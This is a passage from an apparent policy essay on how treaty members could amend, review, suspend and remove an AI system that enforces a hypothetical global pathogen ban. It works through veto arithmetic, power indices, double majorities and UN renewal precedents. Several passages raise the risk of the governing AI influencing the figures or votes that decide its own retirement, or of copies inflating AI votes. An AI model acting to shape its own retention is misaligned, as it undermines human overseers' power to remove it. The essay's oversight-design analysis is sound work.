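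A similar design for the pathogen ban might put members with large biotechnology industries in one group, and members whose weak health systems make an epidemic especially deadly in another. This would protect each interest without fixing which states have it. But the founders would have to decide which interests deserve a group, and people harmed by a technology not yet invented would not have one. The biotechnology group would also be tempted to use its veto to defend its industry against the ban.

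Someone also has to assign members to groups. At the IAEA, a state can win an elected seat only through a regional group, and the groups choose their own members. Mayhew reports that 17 states belonged to no group in 2023. Kazakhstan had tried to join one for over thirty years. In 2025 it announced that it would run against the Philippines for the Far East's seat, and the resulting negotiations got it into that group. Israel still has no group, after Arab states opposed putting it in the Middle East group before a peace settlement. The 1999 amendment would end the problem, but only after 90% of those voting approve a list assigning every member to a region, and members have never adopted one. A mandate should assign members by published data and let a court settle disputes, so that no group can shut out a neighbour.

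### Formulas that update themselves

In 1982 Spain proposed replacing the IAEA's phrase "most advanced" with a calculation. Designated seats would go to the members with the most nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, based on figures the agency had verified, and the total number of seats would grow with the membership. Spain expected 20 states to qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987. Anyone could have checked the result, but the proposal offered little to countries without reactors, and developing countries mostly ignored it.

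A formula prevents lock-in only if it applies without a further vote, and the IMF's quota formula needs one. The US Congress had a similar problem after the 1920 census, which was the first to find that most Americans lived in towns. Representatives of rural areas that would have lost House seats held up redistribution for the whole decade. A 1929 law made redistribution automatic after every census unless Congress decides otherwise. After the 2020 census, New York lost a seat that it would have kept with 89 more residents. Because such small errors can change the result, a mandate needs a deadline for challenges and a court to hear them.

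People who benefit from old population figures can also block a new count. Lebanon divides its main public offices among religious communities, and it has held no official census since 1932, partly because an accurate count would reopen the question of how to divide them. A mandate can guard against this by naming a substitute, such as the UN's population estimates, for any member that refuses a count or publishes an implausible one. The governing AI should not produce the substitute figures, even though it might be able to estimate populations better than anyone, because the figures would help determine who can retire it.

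### Asking people directly

Drafters could bypass governments and ask individuals for their consent. A referendum across sixty countries would need an honest electoral authority in each one. A random sample is cheaper, and its members have time to study the question. The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate policy used a lottery weighted by population density to choose 100 points on the map. Local groups recruited candidates near each point, and a second lottery picked 100 of the candidates.

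The sample has to be large enough that an amendment is unlikely to reach the threshold by luck. Suppose exactly half the population favours an amendment that needs 60% support in the sample. It would pass about 3% of the time with a sample of 100 people and almost never with 1,000. These figures assume a random sample, but most people invited decline, and those who accept tend to be more interested in politics. Organisers can correct for age and education, but not fully for willingness to take part.

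Citizens' assemblies have mostly been advisory, so there is little evidence about giving one the final say. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended in 2017 that the country replace its constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed the next year. A later Irish assembly recommended changing the constitution's clauses on the family and on women's work in the home. Voters rejected both resulting amendments in March 2024, by 68% and 74%, although the government had departed from the assembly's proposals. Members who spend months on a question may come to think differently from the rest of the public, which may be a reason to trust their judgement but makes it harder to call their vote the public's consent. In a mandate, assemblies would be more useful as an additional body that must agree to an amendment, or as a way to put a proposal on the agenda when governments refuse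 to.

### When members change or do not speak for their people

Giving every state one vote rewards states that split. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained separate UN seats for Ukraine and Belarus, although Moscow controlled both. Counting people avoids this problem, since a country of 80 million that divides still has 80 million people. Switzerland has handled the votes of divided cantons in two ways. The halves of Basel, which split in 1833, have shared one vote ever since, while Jura, which left the canton of Bern in 1979, got a full vote after a national referendum approved its creation. A mandate could make successor states share the old vote until the other members admit them separately. Two members that merged would have one vote between them.

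Rival governments that claim the same state are harder to deal with. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, the UN repeatedly put off choosing between the army's nominee and the overthrown government's ambassador, who kept the seat in the meantime. Under the pathogen ban, a court could have a fixed time to decide such disputes. Until it did, the state's vote and population could be left out of both totals, so its absence would neither help nor hinder an amendment.

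Even using the word "state" can give some countries a veto over who takes part. *Egypt Welcomes ILO Resolution Enabling Palestine's Participation* (Nawar, 2026) reports that the ILO's conference voted 394 to 17 in June 2026 to let Palestine take part in its activities. Palestine is still not a full member of the ILO. *ILO Governing Body Recognises Palestine As A State* (Scoop) attributes this to the UN Security Council's failure to recommend Palestine for UN membership. If a mandate were open only to "members of the United Nations", each of the Security Council's five permanent members could keep a new state out.

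Some governments would cast votes on behalf of people they do not represent. Before the American Civil War, slaveholding states got extra seats in the House of Representatives for three-fifths of the people they enslaved, which strengthened the enslavers. Weighting votes by population would strengthen a dictatorship in a similar way. Excluding undemocratic governments would keep out states whose laboratories most need to be inspected under the ban. A milder rule would give every government one vote, but count its population in favour of an amendment only if a free referendum or an independently drawn sample of its people had approved it. Any government could qualify by changing its conduct. A large autocracy might still refuse to join on these terms, and the founders would then have to choose between keeping the fairer rule and bringing more of the world under the ban.

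Neither half of a double majority protects a minority within a state. About 30 million Kurds live mainly in four countries, and they are a minority in each. Naming protected groups also locks in a distribution of power. Bosnia's 1995 constitution reserves the three places in its presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Jewish citizen and a Roma citizen who were barred from standing for the presidency, but Bosnia had not changed the rule fifteen years later. Minorities under the pathogen ban would be better off with enforceable rights, such as a hearing before human judges, than with a fixed share of the votes.

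### Wealth, computing power and the AI itself

A criterion based on wealth or computing power is riskier for a governing AI than for the IMF, because AI could greatly increase both. Suppose members vote in proportion to economic output, and one member that owns most of the advanced AI starts with 25% of total output. If its economy grows by 20% a year and the others grow by 3%, it will have more than half the votes within eight years. It could then vote for rules that favour its own data centres and gain still more votes. A criterion such as "the members most advanced in artificial intelligence" would pass the name-exchange test and have the same effect. Output can still help decide who pays for the inspectors, as long as paying more does not buy votes.

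Counting people is safer only if "people" means humans. If AI systems also counted, a member could gain votes by running more copies of them. Forethought sees this danger in digital citizens. A developer could also train a system to vote a certain way, and all its copies would probably vote the same way. A mandate should therefore count only humans at the start. The governing AI should never vote on its own mandate, even if the members later let other AI systems vote.

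A permanent rule against counting AI systems would also be a form of lock-in. Nobody knows whether some future systems will have interests that deserve a say, and voters have often been wrong about people who had no vote. The founders could leave the question open to an amendment that only humans vote on, and meanwhile appoint a human advocate to argue for the systems' interests. Granting AI systems votes should take more agreement than most amendments, since the new voters could help defeat any proposal to take those votes away. If humans did grant them, they could give all AI systems together a fixed share of the vote, so that nobody could gain voting power by making more copies.

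## Setting the threshold: the arithmetic of vetoes

A voting rule can give a state a veto without naming it, as the IMF's 85% requirement does for the United States. Whether it does depends on the threshold and the largest member's share of the votes.

### The veto formula

If a proposal needs a share *q* of the votes to pass, a member has a veto exactly when its own share exceeds 1 − *q*, because the other members together then hold less than *q*. A threshold of 85% gives a veto to any member with over 15% of the votes, and a threshold of 65% to any member with over 35%. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) gives the example of Germany, which has 18.59% of the EU's population. If the EU raised its population test from 65% to 82% and had no other safeguard, Germany could block any law alone.

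Whether a member with exactly 35% has a veto depends on the rule's wording. The others have exactly 65%, which is enough if the rule requires "at least 65%" but not if it requires "more than 65%".

The same formula applies to blocking coalitions, whose joint share has to exceed 1 − *q*. It also limits how many members can have a veto. At an 85% threshold, at most six can, because each needs more than 15% of the total. At a 65% threshold, the limit is two. If every member has one vote, nobody has a veto under any threshold short of unanimity.

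A member's share of the population depends on which other members are counted. India has about 18% of the world's people. If the sixty members of the pathogen ban included India but covered only half the world's population, India's share would be nearly 36%, and a 65% population test would give it a veto until more countries joined. Counting only the members that respond stops silent governments from holding up an amendment, but it also raises the share of each member that does respond. The threshold therefore has to be low enough that no member could block an amendment alone, even with the largest share it could plausibly reach, which may be well above the largest share today.

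### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

The formula shows which thresholds create vetoes, but not how to choose among the rest. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Econlib), a chapter of their 1962 book, Buchanan and Tullock ask what a member would want before it knows which votes it will lose.

The voting threshold affects a member in two ways. First, it determines how much other people's decisions can harm the member. This harm falls as more members have to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity, when nobody can impose anything on anyone. Second, it determines how much time and effort agreement takes. These rise slowly at first, because a group that needs forty votes out of sixty can ignore a member with exorbitant demands and turn to another. They rise steeply near unanimity, because every member's consent becomes indispensable, so each can try to claim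 the whole benefit of the deal, and the most stubborn do best. Buchanan and Tullock add the value of bargains that never happen to this time and effort. The best threshold minimizes the total of the harm and these bargaining losses.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the harm from being outvoted is 100 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the voting threshold, and the effort of reaching agreement is 10 × *q*/(1 − *q*), which grows without limit as *q* approaches 100%. The sum is lowest where (1 − *q*)² = 10/100, which gives a threshold of about 68%. If the harm is four times as large, the best threshold rises to 84%. If the harm stays at its original level but agreement takes two and a half times as much effort, the best threshold falls to 50%.

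A mandate should therefore have several thresholds. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and much less for ordinary public services. They also find nothing special about a simple majority, since neither the effort of reaching agreement nor the harm people expect from others' decisions changes suddenly at the halfway point. As they point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making* (Econlib), if the effort of reaching agreement were all that mattered, the best rule would be to let one person decide everything. We shouldn't adopt that rule because of the harm that person could do to everyone else.

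The theory is weakest where a drafter most needs it, because it assumes that members cannot foresee which side of future votes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock admit that it has little relevance for a society that splits into predictable camps, one of which is clearly dominant when the rules are written. In the pathogen ban, the five members with the largest biotechnology industries already know that the other 55 could outvote them on inspections. They would therefore rate the first cost much higher than a country with no such industry would, and ask for a higher threshold.

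Failing to agree on an amendment does more harm under a faithful AI enforcer, because the defective rule stays in force and people can't work around it informally. This adds to the case for a lower threshold than a human institution would need.

### Cycles and the 64% rule

A threshold can also be so low that no decision is stable. Suppose the sixty members consider three inspection plans, X, Y and Z. Twenty members rank them X, Y, Z, another twenty rank them Y, Z, X, and the last twenty rank them Z, X, Y. Forty members therefore prefer X to Y, forty prefer Y to Z, and forty prefer Z to X. Under a two-thirds rule, the members could keep replacing one plan with another indefinitely, and the AI would have to enforce each in turn.

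Raising the threshold does not by itself rule out cycles, which are possible under any rule short of unanimity (Caplin and Nalebuff, *On 64%-Majority Rule*, 1988). If the sixty members ranked sixty plans in the same circular order, each starting one place after the previous member, 59 of them would prefer each plan to the next.

Such patterns of opinion are unlikely if the members are fairly similar, and Caplin and Nalebuff show that a threshold of 64% then eliminates every cycle. Their proof places each member at a point on a map, with one dimension for each issue, such as how often to inspect and how heavily to fine. It assumes that each member prefers whichever proposal is closer to their own point, and that the points form a single cloud that thins out from the middle. Their *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) gives conditions under which no proposal can win 64% against the one that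 the average member likes best.

When a rival proposal challenges the average position, the rival's supporters all lie on one side of a straight boundary. If the members' positions are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes, at most 1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))ⁿ of the members can lie on one side of a boundary through the average position, where *n* is the number of issues. That share is 50% for one issue, 56% for two and 58% for three, and it never exceeds 1 − 1/*e*, about 63.2%, however many issues there are.

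The positions of sixty governments are not smoothly distributed, and they form two clusters if the governments divide into exporters and importers of biotechnology. Without assumptions about how positions are distributed, the required threshold can be much higher. Crès and Ünver (2005) give the worst case as 1 − 1/*n* for *n* separate issues, so ten issues could require a threshold of 90%. But they show that the problem largely disappears if members' positions on many issues follow from a few underlying ideological differences. The worst-case majority needed for a stable result then falls towards 50% as the number of issues grows.

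I would treat 64% as a sensible starting point. It suits a mandate meant to avoid lock-in because the position it protects is the average of the members' current views. If their views change, the protected position changes too, and a founding text that nobody would now write can lose by a large enough margin to be overturned.

### Thresholds that survive their own use

Members may also vote to change the threshold itself. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative could win enough votes under that rule to replace it. In their model, voters each have a known probability of wanting change when the next proposal comes up, and work out which threshold would most often give the result they want.

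In one example, four of ten voters almost never want change and the other six almost always do. The cautious four would prefer that any change require eight votes, while the other six would prefer four. The six would not go lower because, when only three people want a change, each of the six is slightly more likely than not to oppose it. Simple majority rule, which takes six votes, is unstable because the six can use it to lower the threshold to four. A threshold of four is also unstable because the cautious voters can use it to raise the threshold again. Only seven and eight are stable, because the six are too few to lower them.

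Some groups have no self-stable rule. In Barbera and Jackson's five-voter example, two cautious voters can raise the threshold from two votes to three, and the other three can then lower it back to two.

The threshold a voter prefers depends on how likely it is to want change compared with the other voters. If all voters are equally likely to want change, they all prefer a simple majority, even if that likelihood is only 1%. Each expects to be on the larger side more often than not, and a simple majority always lets the larger side win. A member that asks for a very high threshold is therefore probably more attached to the founding terms than its partners are, so they have reason to examine what it gets from those terms.

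A constitution can avoid this circularity by setting one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. Barbera and Jackson prove that a stable pair always exists, such as a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing the rule. The more familiar pair, a simple majority and two-thirds, is less secure. It holds if at least a third of the voters do not want to raise the ordinary threshold and at least a third do not want to lower it. If eleven voters in a group of sixteen are keen on change, they make up 69% of the group and can lower the ordinary threshold.

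California had its thresholds the wrong way round, because passing a school bond took two-thirds of the vote while changing that requirement by ballot measure took only a simple majority. In 2000 voters cut the requirement to 55% with a measure that won 53.4% of the vote. It would have failed if a change of threshold had to meet both the old threshold and the new one.

A stable threshold can still be a bad one. It may survive only because the people it harms are too few to change it, which is how lock-in works, and Barbera and Jackson say that they are not ranking constitutions. In their model, every voter also has one equal vote and the membership is fixed. Checking for stability before signing is still useful. The founders can ask each government which threshold it would vote for if the question reopened the next day, then count whether enough governments would favor the same change to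 pass it.

### Why a share of votes is not a share of power

So far we have only distinguished members who have a veto from those who don't, but members without one also differ in influence, and not always in proportion to their votes. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) proposes an index based on every possible order in which the members could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, one member brings the total to 51 or more.

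| Order of joining, by votes held | Running total | Who completes the 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 50, 99, 100 | The member with 49 |
| 50, 1, 49 | 50, 51, 100 | The member with 1 |
| 49, 50, 1 | 49, 99, 100 | The member with 50 |
| 49, 1, 50 | 49, 50, 100 | The member with 50 |
| 1, 50, 49 | 1, 51, 100 | The member with 50 |
| 1, 49, 50 | 1, 50, 100 | The member with 50 |

The member with 50 votes is decisive in four orders out of six, and each of the others is decisive in one. Their power is therefore 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with one, because each can win only by joining the largest member.

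The other common measure, the Banzhaf index, counts the winning coalitions that a member could turn into losing ones by leaving, regardless of order. Here it gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. It fits members who decide independently, as if by tossing coins. The Shapley–Shubik index fits members whose opinions tend to move together because some proposals are more widely acceptable than others, which Petróczy and Csató think describes European governments better. Neither index includes alliances, so neither can predict a particular vote.

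Shapley and Shubik warned that a voting system can hide a bias its designers never intended, and the founders of the European Economic Community soon provided an example. From 1958 to 1973, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other members supplied exactly 11, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025) retell the case in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*.

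Admitting new members also shifts power. Kovács and colleagues calculate that if six Western Balkan countries joined the EU, its smallest members would gain power even though their share of the population would fall. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia then joined as well, every current member would have less power than it has now. The voting rule would stay the same in both cases. Members of the pathogen ban would need to do this calculation when they first choose the threshold and again before each admission.

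### Penrose's square-root rule

If votes and power differ, a drafter has to decide what a fair distribution of power would be. In 1946, while considering votes in the UN General Assembly, the British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose proposed that every citizen of every country should have the same chance of affecting the result. Słomczyński and Życzkowski set out the argument in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*.

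A citizen changes the result of an international vote if their vote tips the result at home and their country's vote tips the result abroad. If citizens vote independently and each side is equally likely to win, the chance that one person's vote tips a national election is proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of voters. It is about 1 in 1,250 with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 with a hundred million. The larger country has a hundred times as many voters, each with a tenth of the influence at home, so it needs ten times the power abroad to give them equal influence overall. A country's power abroad should therefore be proportional to the square root of its population.

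Giving countries votes in that proportion is not quite enough, because a country's share of the votes can differ from its share of the voting power. Słomczyński and Życzkowski looked for a threshold at which the two shares match. They found it at 62% for the 25 members the EU had in 2004, and at 61.4% for 27 members. In simulations with randomly generated populations, the best threshold averaged 66% for ten members and fell as the number of members grew.

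The square-root rule's weak point is its assumption that citizens vote independently. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the winning side would almost always finish within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%, and larger electorates would produce even closer results. Real elections are usually less close. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the prediction on American and European elections and rejected it. The chance that a single vote is decisive falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of voters, so giving countries votes in proportion to population is basically fair, and the square-root rule gives people in large countries too little voting power. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The Fate of the Square Root Law for Correlated Voting*, also treat independence as the law's underlying assumption, and use models from statistical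 physics to study voters who influence one another.

There is also the practical objection that the square-root rule, like one vote per state, rewards states that split. If a country split into two equal halves, each would keep about 71% of the country's original weight (the square root of a half), so together they would have 41% more than before. Both objections favour the plain population count of a double majority.

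### Seven states over thirty years

Invented figures can illustrate the effect of these choices over time. Seven states, A to G, set up a governing AI. At first, A, B, D and G are rich, and most of the others are populous but poor. Over the next thirty years, wealth spreads more evenly and E's population grows quickly.

| State | Population at founding | Population after 30 years | Wealth at founding | Wealth after 30 years |
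|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 4% | 26% | 18% |
| B | 17% | 13% | 18% | 20% |
| C | 18% | 17% | 4% | 14% |
| D | 6% | 5% | 17% | 11% |
| E | 19% | 27% | 3% | 9% |
| F | 8% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| G | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% |

With seven states, there are 128 possible combinations of supporters, from none to all seven. Counting how many of these can pass an amendment under each rule shows how easily that rule lets the members act.

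| Rule | Vetoes at founding | Vetoes after 30 years | Combinations that can amend, at founding and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All seven | All seven | 1 and 1 |
| 85% of wealth, frozen at founding | A, B, D, G | A, B, D, G | 8 and 8 |
| 85% of wealth, re-measured | A, B, D, G | A, B, G | 8 and 5 |
| Four of seven states with 65% of population | None | None | 33 and 34 |

Unanimity gives every state the same power, so it would score as perfectly equal on a power index. But it also makes amendment less likely than any other rule does, so equality of power cannot be the only test.

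Freezing the wealth figures gives A, B, D and G a permanent veto. Together they also hold 87% of the founding wealth, so they can pass an amendment without the other states. The votes of C, E and F therefore never affect the outcome, as was true of Luxembourg's, even though these three states have 45% of the people at the founding and 52% thirty years later.

Re-measuring wealth helps less than a drafter might hope. D's share falls to 11%, so it loses its veto, but A, B and G keep theirs because each still has over 15%. Their joint share has dropped to 58%, so they now need three of the other four states to reach 85%. This gives C, D, E and F some influence, but it also makes amendment harder, with five winning combinations instead of eight. The main problem is the 85% threshold. If the rule required 70% of re-measured wealth, no state would have a veto at either date, since none ever holds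 more than 30%.

Under the last rule, no state comes near the 35% of population that a veto would require, and each state's power stays close to its share of the population. At the founding, G has 28% of the population and 29% of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index, while A has 4% of each. As E's population share rises from 19% to 27%, its power rises from 21% to 27%. Nobody has to agree to this change when it happens, because the rule already provides for it.

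Some pairs of states can still block an amendment. At the founding, six pairs have over 35% of the population: G with B, C, E or F, and E with B or C. B and C together have exactly 35%, so they can't block. Thirty years later, F and G have only 34%, but the other five pairs can still block. G, for example, could stop any amendment for decades as long as E voted with it.

Lower thresholds would make amendment easier still, and they need not change the balance of power between members much. The EU's present rule requires 15 of the 27 states and 65% of the population, so 13.2% of all combinations of states can pass a law. Petróczy and Csató find that requiring 14 states and 61% instead would raise this share to 20.8%, without changing any state's power by more than 3.5% of its current level. By contrast, a Franco-German working group's proposal to set both thresholds at 60% would cut the share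 to 8.4%, because it would raise the number of states required from 15 to 17.

### A minimum size for blocking coalitions

Another way to deal with the pairs is to set a minimum size for a blocking coalition. The EU's treaties require at least four states. If fewer than four governments oppose a law, it passes even if they represent over 35% of the population.

With a floor of three in the seven-state example, one or two states can't block an amendment at either date, whatever their size. Three can block it only if together they have over 35% of the population. Four can always block it, because only three states are left to support it. The number of combinations of states that can pass an amendment rises to 39 at both dates.

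The floor reduces the large states' power. At the founding it cuts G's power from 29% to 21% and raises A's from 4% to almost 10%. Thirty years later, E and G contain 53% of all the people but cannot block an amendment together. They need a third state, and A, with 4% of the people, would be enough. A could ask for a lot in return for its help. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the mandate is for, but a drafter should not present the floor as a technicality to B, C, E and G, which all lose power because of it.

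The drawback is much smaller in a larger body. The EU's floor rules out only 21 of the more than 67 million coalitions that could otherwise block a law, according to Petróczy and Csató, and it hardly changes the power indices. But each of the 21 has only three states, including at least two of the EU's four largest, and such small groups are easier to assemble than most. Germany and France together have 33.75% of the population, so without the floor they could block a law with any one state at least as large as Denmark. Fourteen of the 21 coalitions are of this kind.

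A floor can also make another part of the rule useless. Suppose the seven states keep the floor of three and the population test but require five supporters instead of four. If five or more states support an amendment, at most two oppose it, and the floor prevents two from blocking. If four or fewer support it, it fails on the count of states. The population test never affects the outcome, so the double majority reduces to five votes out of seven. The three smallest states could then block an amendment with 18% of the population at the founding and 17% later.

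If an amendment needs *k* of *n* states, *n* − *k* + 1 opponents can block it by number alone, and the population test matters only if the floor is lower than that. If four of seven states must agree, four opponents can block by number, so the population test still matters with a floor of three. If five of seven must agree, three opponents can block by number, so the floor has to be two. In the EU, 13 opponents can block by number, far above the floor of four. If the pathogen ban required 36 of its 60 members, 25 could block by number, so a floor of four or five would be safe.

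Even a floor of two prevents any single member from blocking an amendment, however large that member becomes. India, with its 36% in the half-filled pathogen ban, could not block alone. The floor also helps when members fail to respond. If C and E ignored a vote at the founding and the rule counted only the others, G would have 44% of the remaining population and, without a floor, could block alone. For votes in which only some governments take part, the EU's treaties set the floor at one more than the smallest number of participating states that together have over 35% of the participants' population. In G's case the formula gives two, so G would need an ally. With all seven states voting, it gives three, both at the founding and thirty years later. A mandate could use the same formula for every vote, provided it also keeps the floor below the number of states that can block regardless of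 their population.

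## Ending the mandate: review, expiry, removal and replacement

When an amendment fails, the old text stays in force. A vote on whether the governing AI should continue governing has no such natural default, so the drafters must decide whether its authority continues or ends if the members can't agree. That default can matter more than the voting threshold.

### Four ways to end or interrupt authority

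An AI's authority can pause in an emergency, lapse on a set date, end by a vote, or pass to a successor. With sixty equal votes, the pathogen ban might handle these cases as follows:

| Route | Trigger | Who decides | Votes needed | Typical abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency suspension | Signs that the AI is doing serious harm | A few members or a court, then all members | 12 for two weeks, then 31 or more | A member gets the AI suspended just before a search |
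| Expiry unless renewed | A date in the mandate | All members | 31 to 40 to renew | Members demand favours for their votes |
| Removal by vote | A proposal from a group of members | All members | 31 to 40 to remove | Members who profit from the AI's decisions block its removal |
| Replacement | A proposal that names a successor | All members | 31 to 40 for the same successor | Supporters of the AI split its opponents between rival successors |

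A few members should be able to start a suspension, but it needs a short time limit so that it does not become a removal in practice. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, cites a 1994 UN Security Council decision that provided for a 100-day suspension of some sanctions on Serbia and Montenegro. The sanctions could return within five days if the Secretary-General made certain findings. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days. A majority of the National Assembly's members can then extend it for up to three months, and every later extension requires 60% of members.

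A rising scale of this kind would suit the pathogen ban. If removing the AI took 40 votes but 31 votes could extend a suspension repeatedly, a majority could retire the AI without winning a removal vote. The number of votes needed to extend a suspension should therefore rise until it matches the number needed for removal. Human inspectors should also take over the AI's right of entry as soon as a suspension starts, because the member that most wants the suspension may be the one whose laboratory the AI is about to search.

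Replacement leaves a similar loophole. Suppose giving the AI a new power takes 40 votes but choosing a successor takes only 31. A majority of 31 could then grant the power by choosing a successor that already has it. To prevent this, the successor should take over the existing mandate word for word, and any new powers should require the usual amendment procedure.

### How the default shifts power

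Requiring two-thirds of the sixty votes lets any 21 members keep the AI if the vote is on removal, or end its mandate if the vote is on renewal. When between 21 and 39 members support the AI, the outcome therefore depends on whether the mandate continues or expires by default. As with amendments, governments that don't vote make the default more likely to stand, unless the rule counts only the votes cast.

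The Security Council used both defaults in the Balkans within four months. In early 1999 it had about 1,050 troops in Macedonia, under a mandate that would expire on 28 February unless the Council renewed it. The United Nations' *Draft Resolution Supported by 13 Members; China Votes Against; Russian Federation Abstains* (1999) records that China's single vote against renewal ended the mission. China said Macedonia was now stable, but the Irish Times' *China uses veto over Taiwan* attributed the veto to Macedonia's decision to open diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

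In June the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1244* (1999) set up an interim administration for neighbouring Kosovo. It would last twelve months and then continue "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", so any permanent member can keep it going by vetoing a decision to end it. Security Council Report's *Kosovo Briefing* (2026) describes the United States as the strongest advocate of phasing the mission out, while Russia opposes any change to its mandate. Under the Macedonian rule, the United States could have ended the mission alone. ZIF (2026), a German centre for peace operations, reports that the Council was still divided over the mission in October 2026.

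Galbraith uses the legal scholar David Caron's term "reverse veto" for the power to block the end of a decision. The United States used this power for years to prevent the Council from easing its sanctions on Iraq, which were imposed around the first Gulf War.

Negotiators can also choose the default outcome so that a veto doesn't protect the wrong side. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions, but the Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto their return if Iran cheated. The deal therefore let any participating state notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach. The sanctions would return automatically thirty days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. They had offered to support an extension if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for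 its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), the resolution to continue the relief got four votes for and nine against. A Russian and Chinese attempt to gain six more months also failed (UN News' *Resolution to avoid ‘snapback’ of UN sanctions on Iran fails* (2025)), and the sanctions returned.

The three European governments asked for concessions related to the deal, but anyone who can refuse renewal can also demand unrelated ones. In 1997 China blocked a UN mission to Guatemala, then let it go ahead ten days later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Vows Veto of Macedonia Force Renewal*, Guatemala had presumably promised to stop supporting Taiwan's bid for UN membership. In the pathogen ban, 21 members could refuse to renew the AI's mandate until the others gave them cheaper vaccines or ignored a border dispute.

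The default matters less as the threshold falls. If removal or renewal takes 51 of the 60 votes, the default applies whenever the AI has between 10 and 50 supporters, but if it takes 31, the default applies only when the members split 30 to 30. This is a good reason to use a simple majority to decide whether the AI continues, even if amendments need more. A double majority somewhat reduces the benefit of a lower threshold, because the default also applies whenever most members want one thing and the members with most of the population want the other.

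The renewal vote also needs to come well before the mandate expires. The Council voted on the Macedonian force three days before its mandate ran out, which left no time to arrange an alternative. The vote on a governing AI's mandate could be held two years before it expires, so that a refusal starts an orderly handover.

### Who gains if the AI vanishes

Members rarely suffer equally when an authority disappears. If the AI stopped enforcing the pathogen ban, the five biotechnology powers would still have intelligence services to watch their rivals and factories to make vaccines. Most of the other 55 members would have neither. The strongest members can therefore make a more credible threat than anyone else to let the AI's mandate lapse, and they may get their way without carrying it out.

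John Nash's standard bargaining model shows the effect. Suppose the AI's work is worth 20 in total to a strong state and a weak one, which they can divide by trading favours. Without the AI, the strong state would have 6 and the weak state nothing. In Nash's solution, each state gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what remains, so the strong state ends up with 13 and the weak one with 7. Now suppose human inspectors would take over after a lapse, making a lapse worth 5 to the weak state. The division would then be 10.5 to 9.5, so a good fallback strengthens weak members even if nobody ever uses it.

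The fallback has to include enforcement. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea (UN News, *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel*). The sanctions had no expiry date and stayed in force, but the Security Council lost its main way of finding out who was breaking them. If a ban similarly outlasted the AI that enforced it, it would mostly restrain the members that would have obeyed it anyway.

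The end of the League of Nations gave South Africa a chance to escape supervision of its rule over South West Africa, a former German colony it governed under a League mandate. *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023) recounts that in 1946 South Africa declared that the mandate had lapsed with the League and denied any duty to accept UN supervision. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the mandate had survived, reasoning that if it had lapsed, South Africa's right to govern the territory would have lapsed too. South Africa stayed anyway, and the territory became independent as Namibia only in 1990.

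Sometimes the strong gain from keeping the authority instead. If the five powers had finished their research on a family of viruses before the ban began, and the ban now prevented newcomers from catching up, those five would want the AI to be hard to retire. Founders therefore cannot assume that either default is neutral. They should work out what each member would have if the AI vanished, and members should do so again at every review, because the answer will change.

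### Reviews that nobody has to request

A review clause requires members to consider whether to continue an arrangement, even if those in charge would rather avoid the question. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The decision needed a majority of all the parties, and the treaty had no rule for what would happen if neither option got one.

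At the conference, in April and May 1995, many states without nuclear weapons feared that indefinite extension would let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons forever. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes how Indonesia and South Africa tied their support to a stronger review process and a set of disarmament goals, including a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. Arab states obtained a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The parties then extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, estimated that up to a third of the parties would have refused without these concessions. Extension needed only a majority, so a third could not have blocked it, but the doubters had bargaining power because the treaty's supporters wanted consensus.

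They could use that power only once, because after the decision the nuclear powers no longer needed anyone's vote to keep the treaty in force. China tested a nuclear weapon four days later, and France announced in June that it would resume testing, according to the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995). States finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has still not entered into force. The review conferences in 2000 and 2010 agreed on further steps towards disarmament. In 2015 the parties could not agree on a final document because the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft's plan for a conference on the Middle East zone, according to the record compiled by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

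Renewing the treaty for 25 years at a time would have preserved the leverage, but as each deadline approached, every state would have wondered whether its neighbours were preparing for the treaty to end. For a governing AI, preserving leverage seems more important than avoiding that uncertainty, provided that the ban and its human inspectors stay in place if the mandate lapses. An ordinary renewal vote should not be able to cancel future expiry dates, because members could then give up the power to reconsider in return for non-binding promises.

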